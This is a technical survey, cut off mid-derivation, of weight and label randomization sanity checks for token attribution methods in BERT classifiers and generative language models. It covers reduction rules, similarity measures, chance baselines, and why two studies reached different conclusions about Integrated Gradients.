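# Weight and label randomization tests for token attribution methods in language models

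## Token attributions and the two randomization tests

A token attribution is a set of scores, one for each word or word piece in a text, intended to show how much each contributed to a language model's output. Engineers use these scores to find out why a classifier made an error or whether it relies on words that shouldn't matter. The scores are easy to compute but hard to check, because nobody knows in advance which words a network with millions of weights used.

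Randomization tests are one way to check token attributions. The tester destroys what the model has learned, either by replacing its weights with random numbers or by training it on shuffled labels, and computes the attributions again. If the attributions barely change, they had little to do with what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed both tests for image classifiers, and other researchers have since applied them to text.

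### Scoring the words of a sentence

Suppose a classifier returns a high number for a favourable film review and a low number for an unfavourable one. For the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", an attribution might give "superb" +0.6, "thin" −0.3 and every other word a value near zero. A positive value means that the word raised the output, and a negative value means that the word lowered it. Software usually displays these values as coloured highlights.

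Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, define an attribution method as a function that takes a model and an input and returns one importance score per input feature. They note that infinitely many sets of scores would fit a single prediction, since there are as many unknown scores as features, and that "importance" has no rigorous definition that could pick out one set. Each method uses its own definition, so methods can disagree. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, illustrate this with one film-review sentence and one model, BERT (a transformer network that Google pretrained on large amounts of text). Of four common methods, one gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it somewhere in the middle.

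The model turns token $i$ into an embedding, a vector $x_i$ that has several hundred entries in BERT. Let $f$ be the number to explain. For a classifier, $f$ is the score of one class, either before conversion to a probability (a logit) or after. For a model that generates text, $f$ can be the score of the next token, as in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022). To explain why the model predicted one word rather than another, that paper uses the difference between the two words' scores as $f$.

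The gradient $g_i = \partial f / \partial x_i$ measures how fast the output $f$ changes with each entry of the embedding $x_i$. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the embedding, and for text this is usually the dot product $g_i \cdot x_i$.

Gradient and gradient times input can give very different attributions, even for a toy classifier. Suppose the classifier sums weighted embeddings, $f = \sum_i w \cdot x_i$, with weights $w = (2, -1)$ and embeddings $(3, 1)$ for "superb", $(-1, 1)$ for "thin" and $(0.5, 1)$ for "plot". The gradient equals $w$ for every token, so it does not distinguish "superb" from "thin". Gradient times input gives 5, −3 and 0, which are the amounts the three words add to the output.

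Real networks bend, and then a gradient at a single point can mislead. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Moving from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.993, but the curve has flattened by the time it gets to 1, and the gradient there is only about 0.034. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $b$ to the input:

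$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha (x - b)\big)\, d\alpha .$$

In the example, it returns the full 0.993. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property called completeness. The baseline $b$ represents the absence of information. For text, people use a vector of zeros or the embedding of the model's mask, padding or unknown-word token.

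SmoothGrad adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings $K$ times, computes an attribution for each noisy copy and takes the mean, $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k E(x + \varepsilon_k)$, where $E$ is usually the gradient. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) describes a text version that computes the length of each token's gradient vector for each noisy copy, then averages those lengths.

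Other methods need no derivatives and only run the model on altered sentences. Leave-one-out removes token $i$ and records the change in the model's score, $f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i)$. LIME masks many random subsets of the tokens, runs the model on each altered sentence, and fits a linear regression that predicts the score from which tokens were present. The regression gives more weight to altered sentences closer to the original, and its coefficients are the attributions.

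KernelSHAP fits the same kind of regression with a particular choice of weights. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, an altered version that keeps $s$ of them gets the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)} .$$

With these weights and every possible subset in the regression, the coefficients equal the Shapley values of cooperative game theory. The Shapley value of token $i$ is the average change in output when that token is added to the sentence, taken over all orders in which the tokens could be added. The nine-word example has 512 subsets, but a two-hundred-word review has far too many, so in practice KernelSHAP uses a sample. Wang and colleagues point out a weakness in all these removal methods. Deleting a word also damages the sentence, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop in the score comes from the missing word and how much from the damage.

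Attention weights differ from other token attributions because the model already computes them. A transformer layer builds each token's new vector as a weighted average over the tokens of the text. Many researchers have interpreted these weights as importance scores, but this interpretation has long been disputed. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) recounts that Jain and Wallace found many quite different sets of attention weights that left the model's output almost unchanged, and that Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this did not rule out attention as an explanation.

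### From a vector to one number

The gradient methods return a score for every entry of a token's embedding, whereas a pixel in a greyscale image has only one value to score. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) observes that embedding dimensions have no readable meaning, so several hundred scores for "superb" don't help a reader. A reduction is the rule that turns a token's scores into one number. The two usual choices are the signed sum, $\sum_k s_{ik}$, and the L2 norm, $\sqrt{\sum_k s_{ik}^2}$, where $s_{ik}$ is the score of entry $k$ of token $i$. (The dot product in gradient times input is already a signed sum.) Entries can cancel in a signed sum. For example, the scores $(2, -2)$ add up to zero, though their norm is about 2.8. The norm avoids cancellation but is never negative, so "thin" and "superb" would both get large positive scores.

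The way a gradient is reduced to one score per token can greatly affect how well it identifies the tokens a model relies on, as Bastings and colleagues showed in a test with a known answer. They inserted artificial marker tokens into copies of training texts so that the markers alone decided the label. Models trained with these texts reached nearly 100% accuracy on test texts labelled by the markers, while models trained without them stayed at 50%, so the former must have relied on the markers. They then measured what share of the markers each method placed at the top of its ranking. On BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient reached a precision of 0.99 or more in seven of nine combinations of dataset and marker rule. The mean over the entries of the same gradients, which ranks tokens exactly as a signed sum does, reached only 0.34 to 0.46, and gradient times input reached 0.29 to 0.59.

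The results differed on an LSTM, an older recurrent architecture. Gradient times input found every single-token marker, and the L2 gradient found only about half of the markers when the rule involved two tokens. The choice of baseline for Integrated Gradients also mattered. On BERT, a zero baseline gave the same precision as gradient times input, and a mask-token baseline raised it from 0.59 to 0.99 for single markers in long film reviews. All these figures come from one training run per model, so small differences deserve little trust, but a gap between 0.99 and 0.4 is large. For text, "the gradient" does not fully specify a method without the reduction that turns each token's gradient into a single score.

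### Why convincing highlights are weak evidence

For some years people judged attribution methods mostly by eye. Chaszczewicz notes that SmoothGrad's developers said they had no ground truth to measure against and followed earlier work in assessing the maps visually.

Adebayo and colleagues used an edge detector to show how unreliable such a visual assessment is. An edge detector is a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture, using no classifier or training data. They compared its output with the saliency maps (attributions drawn as images) of Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and it looked strikingly like some of the maps. The edges even tended to fall on the parts of the photograph that seemed relevant to the right class. A viewer who already knows that the picture shows a bird sees the outline of a bird and takes it for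 the reason behind the classification.

A counterpart for text would be a program that highlights every word found in a dictionary of opinion words. It would mark "thin" and "superb" in the example sentence without running the classifier.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard names for two properties of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They argue that human judgement can only measure plausibility, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that people work better with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random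 punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

Predictive validity is how well attributions let someone predict the model's outputs on inputs that were not used to compute them. The nearest established procedure is forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg credit to Doshi-Velez and Kim. People see an input and its explanation, but not the model, and guess the model's decision. The explanation is for that same input, whereas predictive validity concerns new ones. For example, a reader who sees that "superb" got a high score in one review might try to predict what the model will do with "superb" in another. A faithful attribution may not help with this, for instance if the word mattered only because of the words around it. And the dictionary of opinion words might let a reader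 predict an accurate sentiment classifier's outputs rather well, even though it is not faithful at all.

Faithfulness is the hardest of these qualities to assess, because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly and researchers have to use proxies that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

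### The two tests

Adebayo and colleagues looked for invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that leave a method's output the same, rather than trying to define the correct attribution for an input. If the output stays the same when the model changes, it carries no information about what changed and cannot explain anything that depends on it. The edge detector is the extreme case because no change to the classifier affects its output. A tester can therefore change something that should matter and check whether the attributions change.

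In the weight randomization test, which Adebayo and colleagues call the model parameter randomization test, the tester computes attributions for a trained model, replaces its weights with random values, and compares the new attributions for the same inputs with the originals. A model's weights store what it has learned, so attributions need to depend on them to be useful for debugging. Adebayo and colleagues ran the test in two forms. The cascading form starts at the output layer and randomizes one more layer at a time towards the input, and the tester compares attributions after each step. The independent form randomizes one layer at a time while the others keep their trained weights, which helps locate the layers on which an attribution depends.

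In the label randomization test, which the original paper calls the data randomization test, the tester shuffles the training labels and then trains a second model of the same architecture on them. Large networks can fit shuffled labels by memorising them. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled training data, while test accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. They then compared this model's attributions with those from a model that had learned the true labels. Both models have trained weights, but only the one trained on true labels had a real relation between inputs and labels to learn. In their example, if the explanation for a CT scan stays the same when the model is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it does not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

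Both tests need a measure of how similar two attributions are. For most comparisons, Adebayo and colleagues used Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two attributions put the features in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. They computed it both with the signs kept (a signed comparison) and after taking absolute values (a magnitude comparison). For photographs, they added two measures of visual similarity. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps with pure noise, and all four averaged within 0.002 of zero.

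### Results on images

The experiments covered Inception v3, which was randomized in 17 steps, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM is a method for convolutional networks that combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weighting each by its gradient.

Guided Backpropagation, a modified gradient that discards negative values at each rectifier unit during the backward pass, failed the weight randomization test. Its maps often look very clean, but they stayed the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomized. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM by Guided Backpropagation, also failed. When the researchers tested a network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps with trained weights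 and with completely random ones.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results on both tests. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized Inception v3 from the top layer down, the shape of a bird remained visible in the maps after several blocks had been randomized, and comparing the magnitudes of the scores also showed that the maps still resembled the originals. However, the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Similarly, in the label test on handwritten digits, the signs of the scores changed but the digit remained visible.

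The cause is the multiplication by the input. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed image by random vectors instead of gradients and found that the image's structure dominated the product. The effect is strongest for sparse images such as digits on a black background, where a pixel with value zero scores zero whatever the weights are.

The toy classifier behaves the same way. Replacing its weights $(2, -1)$ with a random draw, say $(-1, 1)$, changes gradient times input for "superb", "thin" and "plot" from 5, −3 and 0 to −2, 2 and 0.5. This reverses the signed order, but "plot" still has the smallest magnitude. More generally, if the new weights are independent normal numbers with mean zero and equal variance, the typical size of $w \cdot x_i$ is proportional to the length of $x_i$. Tokens with long embeddings therefore tend to keep scores of large magnitude, while each score is equally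 likely to be positive or negative.

Later summaries oversimplify this result. The tables in Sarpong and Commey's survey list Integrated Gradients and gradient times input as passing and the GradCAM family as partially passing. Adebayo and colleagues, however, named the gradient and GradCAM as the methods that pass, and reported that visual inspection and signed rankings disagree for methods that multiply by the input. The original account is safer to rely on. Integrated Gradients does well when attributions are compared with their signs and much worse when only magnitudes are compared, and in text, taking an L2 norm discards the signs before any comparison.

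## Running the weight randomization test on a language model

The weight randomization test takes only a few lines of code on a text classifier, but it requires several choices, any one of which can turn a pass into a failure.

1. Compute a token attribution for each of a set of texts with the trained model, and record which class it explains.
2. Copy the model and replace some or all of the copy's weights with random values.
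3. Compute attributions for the same texts and classes with the copy.
4. Reduce each token's vector of scores to one number, using the same rule for both models.
5. Measure how similar the two attributions of each text are, and average over the texts.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with new random weights, and compare the average with the similarity of unrelated attributions.

A method passes if the similarity falls to about the level of unrelated attributions. Adebayo and colleagues asked for a substantial difference but set no numerical threshold, so the tester has to choose one.

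### One pair of attributions, opposite verdicts

Suppose a sentiment classifier and its randomized copy give these scores for "the film is not very good":

| | the | film | is | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Randomized | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.03 | 0.60 | −0.15 | −0.80 |

Spearman correlation depends only on ranks. For $n$ tokens, it equals $1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between token $i$'s ranks in the two attributions. With signed values, the squared differences add up to 68, so the correlation is −0.94. With absolute values, only "not" and "good" swap ranks, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is +0.94.

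The cosine similarity between the two lists of scores is −0.96 with signs and +0.97 using their absolute values. It is the dot product of the lists divided by the product of their Euclidean lengths. The tokens "not" and "good" have the two largest magnitudes in both rows, so the Jaccard overlap of the top two is 1.

The method fails the test if the tester compares magnitudes, because it highlights the same two words after the weights are randomized. It passes if the tester keeps the signs and looks for low similarity, but that pass is doubtful. Unrelated attributions would score near zero, whereas a score of −0.94 means that the second attribution is close to the first with its signs reversed.

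### Which weights to randomize

A text classifier built on a pretrained encoder learns about language in general during pretraining and about the task during fine-tuning. Randomizing only the head mostly removes what it learned about the task. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested attributions this way in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. Their classifiers averaged the encoder's token vectors and passed the result through a layer of 512 units and an output layer, and they randomized only those two layers. For the standard size of BERT, the two layers have about 0.4 million weights, compared with roughly 110 million in the encoder.

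The randomized models could still separate the classes. On SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, randomization reduced accuracy from 0.87 to 0.21 for BERT and from 0.90 to 0.80 for DistilRoBERTa, a smaller related model. Guessing would give about 0.5. Swapping the randomized BERT model's two labels would raise its accuracy to 0.79, so it still distinguished favourable from unfavourable sentences but usually assigned them the wrong labels.

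A short derivation shows why attributions can also survive a new head. Let $z$ be the vector that the encoder passes to the head, $J_i = \partial z / \partial x_i$ the matrix of its derivatives with respect to token $i$'s embedding, and $h = \partial f / \partial z$ the gradient of the head. The chain rule gives $g_i = J_i^\top h$. A new head changes $h$ and leaves every $J_i$ as it was. If the entries of $h$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then

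$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_i\|^2 = \sigma^2 \|J_i\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\|J_i\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $J_i$. A token with a strong effect on the encoder's output therefore tends to have a long gradient under any head. The L2 norm may rank the tokens in much the same order before and after, and the method would still be responding to weights, namely the ones the tester left alone.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) applied cascading randomization to a BERT sentiment classifier in 14 steps: the output layer, a small pooling layer below it, and then the twelve encoder layers from last to first. Their list of steps does not include the embedding table, which holds the vector for each word piece.

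In a language model, the input vector $x_i$ is itself learned, so the tester has to decide whether to randomize the embedding table too. This question doesn't arise for images, because pixels are not weights. The choice affects both gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, since both multiply by $x_i$. If the table keeps its trained values, tokens with long embeddings tend to keep scores of large magnitude, as in the toy classifier. Redrawing the table from a normal distribution removes this advantage, because random vectors with 768 entries nearly all have the same length, to within about 2.5%. "Fully randomized" can describe either procedure, so a paper should state whether the embedding table was randomized.

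Randomizing a single layer is harder to interpret in a transformer than in a plain stack of layers, because skip connections add each layer's input to its output and so carry information around the random layer. Randomizing from the top has a related flaw, because features from the intact lower layers persist into the random upper ones. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), who describe this flaw in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, prefer to randomize from the bottom up, or to compare attributions only after randomizing the whole model.

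Stopping the randomization partway can also make the result inconclusive. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) replaced only the last three feed-forward layers of VGG16, an image classifier, and found structural similarities of about 0.45 to 0.56 between the old and new maps. Identical images score 1, so these values show neither a clear change nor a clear lack of one.

### How to draw them

Most testers reinitialize the weights as if training were about to begin. Adebayo and colleagues used a truncated normal distribution and got the same results with a uniform one. Zafar and colleagues used He initialization, which sets the variance of a layer's weights based on the layer's width.

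The choice is not always harmless. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used Xavier initialization, a similar scheme, on an Inception image classifier, and measured how far Integrated Gradients departed from completeness, that is, how badly its scores matched the change in output between the baseline and the input. The error rose from 2.8 to more than 12 million after they had randomized several blocks. They suspect that the random network was much less smooth, which also makes the numerical integral inaccurate, and they warn that this depends on the randomization technique. An attribution can then change because the integration broke down, and the test would count this as sensitivity to the weights. (On BERT, the error stayed tiny throughout.)

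The alternative is to permute the trained weights. Binder (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top Down Randomization Based Sanity Checks*, describes the test as a random permutation of the parameters in one or more layers. According to *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, also permutes the weights. That paper used Quantus to shuffle them from the top down, from the bottom up and one layer at a time.

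Permuting a layer's weights keeps the same values, including the outliers, so it preserves the layer's scale. Freshly initialized weights can be much smaller than trained ones. Each layer then adds little to the skip connection, and the embeddings reach the output almost unchanged. A method that depends on the embeddings could therefore look more stable under fresh weights than under permuted ones, even though both models are equally useless.

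### Which class to explain

Hedström and colleagues define the test with the class held fixed, so the randomized model's attribution explains the same class as the original. Otherwise, the comparison could reflect a change of class as well as a change of weights. In a two-class model, where $f$ is the difference between the class scores, explaining the other class reverses the sign of every attribution score. In the example above, if the tester explained the class predicted by the randomized copy, and that was the other class, the signed Spearman correlation would change from −0.94 to +0.94.

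Zafar and colleagues instead kept only the texts for which both models predicted the same class. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) narrowed 200 retrained models to a subset with no significant differences in accuracy, then applied the same filter. The filter discards far more texts when one of the models is randomized. On SST-2, BERT was right 87% of the time and its randomized copy 21%, so they can agree on at most 34% of sentences (21% where both are right and 13% where both are wrong). The average then covers only an unusual subset, at most about a third of the data, that depends on the random head, whereas holding the class fixed keeps every text.

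### The reduction

The two BERT studies combined the scores over the embedding entries differently. Kokhlikyan and colleagues summed them with their signs. They believe this makes attributions more sensitive to randomization, since positive and negative entries cancel and the structure of the input cancels with them. Zafar and colleagues used the L2 norm for the gradient methods, because the resulting rankings needed fewer deletions to flip the model's prediction in almost every case they tried.

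That is a sensible reason for choosing a reduction, but that choice rules out a signed comparison. A tester has to run both signed and unsigned comparisons to find out whether the method itself fails or only its reduction does.

### What unrelated attributions would score

The Spearman correlation between unrelated rankings averages zero, but individual values vary widely when the text is short. Their standard deviation for $n$ ranked items is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.45 for six tokens, 0.23 for twenty and 0.003 for the pixels of a 299 × 299 image. A correlation of 0.3 would therefore be very strong evidence of similarity for a single image but almost no evidence for a single sentence.

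Cosine similarity also averages zero for unrelated signed scores, but well above zero for magnitudes. If the scores are independent normal numbers, the cosine between two long lists of their absolute values is about $2/\pi \approx 0.64$. A cosine of 0.65 between two sets of L2 norms is therefore about what chance predicts, and is not evidence that the method ignores the weights.

The chance level of Jaccard@25% takes a little more work. A text of 20 tokens has a top set of five. If two such sets are drawn at random, the number $m$ of shared tokens follows the hypergeometric distribution, with a mean of 1.25. The union then contains $10 - m$ tokens, so the expected overlap is

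$$\sum_{m=0}^{5} \frac{\binom{5}{m}\binom{15}{5-m}}{\binom{20}{5}} \cdot \frac{m}{10-m} \approx 0.15 .$$

The neutral value is the overlap expected by chance, not 0 or 0.5. An average of 0 would mean that the two attributions systematically have different top tokens, and 0.5 means that they share more than three of five. For long texts the chance level approaches $q/(2-q)$, where $q$ is the fraction of tokens in the top set: 0.05 for the top tenth, 0.14 for the top quarter and 0.33 for the top half. Because the chance level changes with K, overlaps at different values of K are not comparable without correction.

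Two examples from Zafar and colleagues illustrate the measure. In one, two attributions shared two of their six top tokens, an overlap of 0.2, which is hardly better than chance. In the other, a trained classifier and its head-randomized copy scored a headline about a fall in Nokia's share price. The overlap was 1 because their top eight tokens, which included a comma and a full stop, were the same, although in a different order.

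Punctuation and the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text push the overlap above the theoretical chance level when they rank high in every attribution. *XU-RS* (2026), which attributes the answers of Llama and SmolLM3 models, excludes both and admits only tokens that contain a letter or digit. A tester can also measure the baseline overlap directly by randomizing two copies of the model with different random draws and comparing their attributions. The overlap between them cannot come from the training of the weights randomized in both copies.

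The tester also needs to measure the ceiling, which is the correlation between repeated runs on the same trained model, because some methods are random. KernelSHAP, for example, samples subsets of tokens, so two runs will differ. If they correlate at 0.7, and the correlation after randomization is 0.6, the drop is only 0.1. A tester who assumed a ceiling of 1 would calculate a drop of 0.4.

### Measures that reward noise

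A method that returned fresh random numbers for every input would pass the test, because its attributions before and after randomization would have low similarity. Hedström and colleagues argue that Spearman correlation and structural similarity favour noisy gradient methods for this reason. To correct this, they average each attribution over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing. On image classifiers, the averaging made gradient maps look considerably more similar before and after randomization, but barely affected methods such as Guided Backpropagation.

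They also propose an alternative that does not compare pairs. It sorts the scores into bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and reports the relative rise $(\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e))/\xi(e)$ from the trained model's attribution $e$ to the fully randomized model's attribution $\hat e$. An attribution that depends on the weights should become more disordered when they are randomized.

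For short texts, the number of histogram bins can determine the test's outcome, because a sentence may have only a handful of scores, while an image can have tens of thousands of pixels to fill the bins. In the six-token example, four equal bins between −1 and 1 give counts of 1, 0, 4, 1 for the trained scores and 1, 3, 1, 1 for the randomized ones, so the entropy rises by 43%. Three equal bins give counts of 1, 4, 1 for both, so the entropy doesn't change.

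Test results for image models also depend on the similarity measure. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), LIME and KernelSHAP maps from before and after full randomization had a low rank correlation, but a correlation of about 0.86 when the measure compared edge directions. Both methods score patches of the input image, and the outlines of these patches stay the same when the weights change. Text has no such outlines, so edge-based measures have no direct counterpart for language models.

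### How many random draws

Zafar and colleagues describe one randomized copy for each trained model. In 15 of their 16 combinations of model and dataset, the top quarter of tokens under KernelSHAP overlapped by 0.14 to 0.45 between the trained and randomized models. The exception was RoBERTa on long film reviews, where the overlap was 0.85. They suspect that this random head happened to predict the same class for every text. (Their discussion names DistilBERT, but the odd values in their tables are for RoBERTa.) Only testing more random heads can show whether the high overlap was bad luck or a property of the method. Adding more texts would not help, because every text passes through the same random head.

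Kokhlikyan and colleagues drew new weights ten times per layer. For Integrated Gradients, the median signed similarity on BERT was close to zero. But signed similarities can average to zero even if every draw reproduces the original attribution up to a change of sign, and more draws don't fix this. Initialization schemes are symmetric, so a set of output weights and its negative are equally likely. Negating the output layer negates the logit $f$, and with it every score from gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, leave-one-out or exact Shapley values. A signed correlation of −0.94 is therefore as likely as one of +0.94, and the expected signed similarity is zero as soon as the output layer is random.

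This helps explain why the signed correlations of Adebayo and colleagues collapsed almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. It also makes a signed average near zero weak evidence that a method depends on anything below the output layer. The average absolute correlation is more informative. It would be about 0.18 for unrelated attributions of 20 tokens, so a value of 0.6 would show that the attribution had survived randomization with its sign randomly flipped.

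| Choice | Zafar and colleagues | Kokhlikyan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights replaced | Classification head | Output layer down to first encoder layer |
| Reduction for gradient methods | L2 norm | Signed sum |
| Similarity | Jaccard@25% | Cosine, Spearman, Euclidean distance |
| Random draws | One | Ten per layer |

With designs this far apart, the two studies could disagree about Integrated Gradients without either having made a mistake.

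### Generative models

A model that generates text has no separate classification head. Its last layer, the unembedding matrix, turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix as their embedding table. In these models, randomizing the output layer also replaces the input vectors, so strictly head-only randomization is impossible.

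The target changes as well. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines a token attribution method for such models as a function of the model, the input $X$, a set of sources within it and the generated sequence $Y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, which returns one score per source. A natural choice of $f$ for a whole continuation is its log-probability,

$$f = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) .$$

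For a weight randomization test, $Y$ has to come from the trained model and stay fixed, because the randomized copy would generate gibberish. This corresponds to holding the class fixed when testing a classifier.

A freshly initialized model gives nearly the same probability to every token, whatever the prompt. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that is about 0.00002 each, or a log-probability of −10.8. Deleting a word from the prompt therefore barely changes the probabilities, and by completeness, the Integrated Gradients scores add up to almost zero.

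Rank correlation and cosine similarity ignore scale, so they can rate a randomized model's tiny scores as similar to the trained model's large ones. Normalized maps can also look alike when one accounts for a large difference in the output and the other for almost none. Testers should therefore report the raw totals too. *A Note about* (2018) did this for handwritten digits, printing the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores under each map as the layers were randomized.

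The architecture by itself may make attributions from trained and random weights somewhat similar. A generative transformer computes its next-token prediction from the vector at the last position. The last token's embedding reaches that vector directly through the skip connections, while all other tokens reach it only through attention. The last token could therefore receive a large score with both trained and random weights, which is another reason to compare randomized copies with each other.

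Four searches of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no weight randomization test of token attributions on a generative language model. That is too few searches to prove that none exists, but the test is not routine. Recent work on these models checks attributions by altering the input instead. For example, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) zeroes out either the highest-scoring tokens or all the others in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and measures the change in the output probability.

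Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the most similar study, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They tested sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activations into features, on the Pythia family of generative models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They randomized the models in three ways that would also suit tests of token attributions. They redrew every weight matrix from a normal distribution with the trained matrix's mean and variance, did the same but kept the trained embedding and unembedding matrices, and used Pythia's published weights from before the first training step. All the randomized models predicted text very poorly.

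Features from random models received automated interpretability scores similar to those from trained models, especially in the larger models. However, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in the trained model, which did not happen in the random models. Models with weights randomly redrawn at the trained scale resembled the trained model more closely than Pythia with its starting weights did, probably because training changes the size of the weights. Someone who tests token attributions with only the starting weights might mistake the effect of this change in scale for the effect of losing what the model learned.

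## Gradient methods and KernelSHAP on randomized BERT classifiers

In 2021, two groups applied the weight randomization test to BERT-type classifiers and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Kokhlikyan and colleagues concluded that attributions respond more strongly to random weights in text than in images, while Zafar and colleagues concluded that gradient methods and KernelSHAP can both fail. Both studies tested Integrated Gradients. Their results are probably compatible, because one group kept the signs of the gradient scores and the other discarded them, and a random classification head seems to disturb the signs much more than the sizes.

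### Integrated Gradients under cascading randomization

Kokhlikyan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, using a standard library's default settings. They then randomized the model from the output layer down and computed two versions of Integrated Gradients. The usual "global" version multiplies the averaged gradient by $x_i - b_i$, the difference between the token's embedding and the baseline. The "local" version returns the averaged gradient without this multiplier. For both versions, they summed the signed values over each token's embedding entries and then normalized the scores by their L2 norm. This normalization preserves the signs, unlike an L2 reduction, which takes the L2 norm over the embedding entries.

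Both versions passed. The median cosine similarity and median Spearman correlation with the original attributions were both close to zero. The new attributions were already far from the originals in Euclidean distance after the first step, when only the output layer was random.

The experiment's main plots show ten random draws per layer for what appears to be a single sentence, and the averaged results cover ten sentences. Kokhlikyan and colleagues report that the averages follow the same pattern, but ten sentences are too few to estimate how often a method fails on unusual inputs.

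The result is also less informative than it looks, because a random output layer alone brings the expected signed similarity to zero. One example seems to show this. The paper highlights the sentence "it is such a fantastic movie" for each model and prints a number beside it that appears to be the total of the Integrated Gradients scores. The number is 4.34 for the trained model and between −0.84 and 0.40 for the 14 randomized models, where it is positive in five and negative in nine.

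The Spearman correlations varied more from draw to draw than they did for images. Short sentences alone could explain this, because the correlation between unrelated rankings of seven tokens (the six words and BERT's start marker) has a standard deviation of 0.41. But the correlations would also spread widely around zero, with many values near −1 and +1, if randomization preserved the attributions but reversed all their signs in some draws. The median cannot distinguish these two explanations.

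Kokhlikyan and colleagues also measured max-sensitivity, the largest change in an attribution when the embeddings move very slightly. For the global version, it was 0.33 in the trained model and between 0.27 and 0.34 in the randomized ones. They take the low values as a sign of trustworthy explanations, but a model with random weights scored about as well as the trained one. Max-sensitivity on BERT therefore seems to reflect how smooth the network is rather than what it has learned.

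### What the input multiplier does

The image result that Kokhlikyan and colleagues wanted to compare with text was already disputed. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a workshop paper that preceded their better-known one, reported that random networks produce explanations visually and numerically similar to those of trained networks. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods...* that the similarity came from two choices in the analysis.

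One choice was to include pixels that must score zero. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives zero to every black pixel, and these make up nearly 80% of a picture of a handwritten digit. When scores are ranked by absolute value, these pixels tie for last place in both rankings, which raises the Spearman correlation. Sundararajan and Taly showed that this correlation exceeds 0.8 for unrelated positive scores even if only half of the features are zero in both sets.

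The other choice was to take absolute values. The correlation fell to zero when the signs were kept. When absolute values were used for only the non-black pixels, it dropped sharply once the output layer was random and then levelled off at about 0.4. Sundararajan and Taly reproduced this plateau without a network by multiplying the images by random vectors. The average correlation between two such products was 0.424, so the remaining similarity came from the images themselves.

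Padding can inflate the correlation between attributions from the original and randomized models. Software often pads short sentences with extra tokens, and the model's attention mask stops these from affecting the output, so their scores are zero under any weights. In a sentence with 20 real tokens and 108 padding tokens, the Spearman correlation between two sets of score magnitudes would be about 0.99 even if the magnitudes for the real tokens were unrelated. Testers need to remove the padding before comparing scores.

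A simple calculation shows when the multiplier itself matters. If the gradient entries are independent random numbers, gradient times input for token $i$ is a normal random number multiplied by the length of $x_i$. (For Integrated Gradients, replace $x_i$ by $x_i - b_i$.) Take the logarithm of the score's magnitude. The random factor contributes a variance of $\pi^2/8 \approx 1.23$, and the lengths contribute some variance $\tau^2$. For two unrelated random gradients, the correlation between the log magnitudes is therefore

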